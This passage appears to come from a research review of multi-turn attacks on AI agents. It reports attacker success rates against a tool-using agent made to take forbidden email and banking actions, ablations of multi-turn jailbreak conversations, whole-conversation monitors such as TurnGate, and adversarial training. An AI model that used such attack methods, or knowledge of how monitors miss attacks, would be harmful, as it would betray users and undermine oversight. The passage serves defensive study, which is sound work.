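In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks more directly. They trained attackers against an AI agent with access to tools such as email and banking, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. The highest success rate during training was 73.1% for an attacker limited to one turn and 77.4% for one allowed up to three. If these rates are averages over the 41 test tasks, the difference amounts to fewer than two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

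Nellessen and Kachman's trained attacker succeeded in 67.0% of single attempts and had an 80.4% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For an untrained attacker, the figures were 1.7% and 15.0%.

Wei and colleagues also tested directly whether earlier messages prepare later ones. They took successful conversations, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the victim wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest sequence that got as far as the original. In conversations of three or more turns, this sequence contained only 50% to 60% of the messages on average. For one attack method, the average was 51% across 111 successful five-turn conversations.

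In more than half of the two-turn conversations, the last message alone was enough, so the first had done nothing to prepare the victim. In the five-turn conversations, however, 51% is between two and three messages. That is enough for a short plan, since the planned attack in the junction example needs only two disturbances. If an attacker had stalled the robot three times before turning it and making it fall, the robot would still have fallen without the first three disturbances.

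The result also depends on the attacker already knowing which later messages to send. Wei and colleagues point out that the removed messages may have helped to find the later ones. In that case, they were useful because they showed the attacker how the victim responds, not because they prepared the victim. The result may also be somewhat biased towards short sequences. If the victim's replies vary randomly, testing several lengths and keeping the shortest success gives short sequences extra chances to work.

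### Judging the whole conversation

A monitor that checks each message separately can miss an intention that becomes clear only over several turns. Wei and colleagues list several defences that use more of the conversation. Some analyse the whole dialogue or a running summary of it, and others add up evidence of risk from turn to turn, much as a cumulative test detects a small bias in a sensor. One changes the model's replies to interrupt an attack.

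TurnGate, another of these defences, either lets the conversation continue or blocks it after each turn. Its original training method scores each decision by the rewards from that turn and all later ones. Wei and colleagues tried shorter windows of turns, the shortest covering only the current turn. Once they had adjusted the blocking threshold, the monitor's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points across windows.

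The monitor with the short reward window still read the conversation so far. The experiment therefore suggests that a monitor doesn't need to learn from distant consequences, but it doesn't show that it could ignore earlier messages. In terms of the junction example, a defender that recognises the ledge when the robot reaches it may not need to work out at J how the attack will end.

Developers can also train the model against a learned attacker, as in the alternating methods for robots. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that robustness to an attacker's planted instructions rose fairly steadily during such training, including on tests not used in the training. This training also gave better final results than the alternatives. The experience with KataGo suggests a harder test, which is to train a new attacker against the finished model.

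Protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Nellessen and Kachman tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist instructions hidden in documents and other data. Their conversational attacker succeeded against this model 39.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from. They ran the fine-tuned model without the separate channel for untrusted data that the defence relies on. The model is commonly deployed this way, but the comparison doesn't show the defence at its best.
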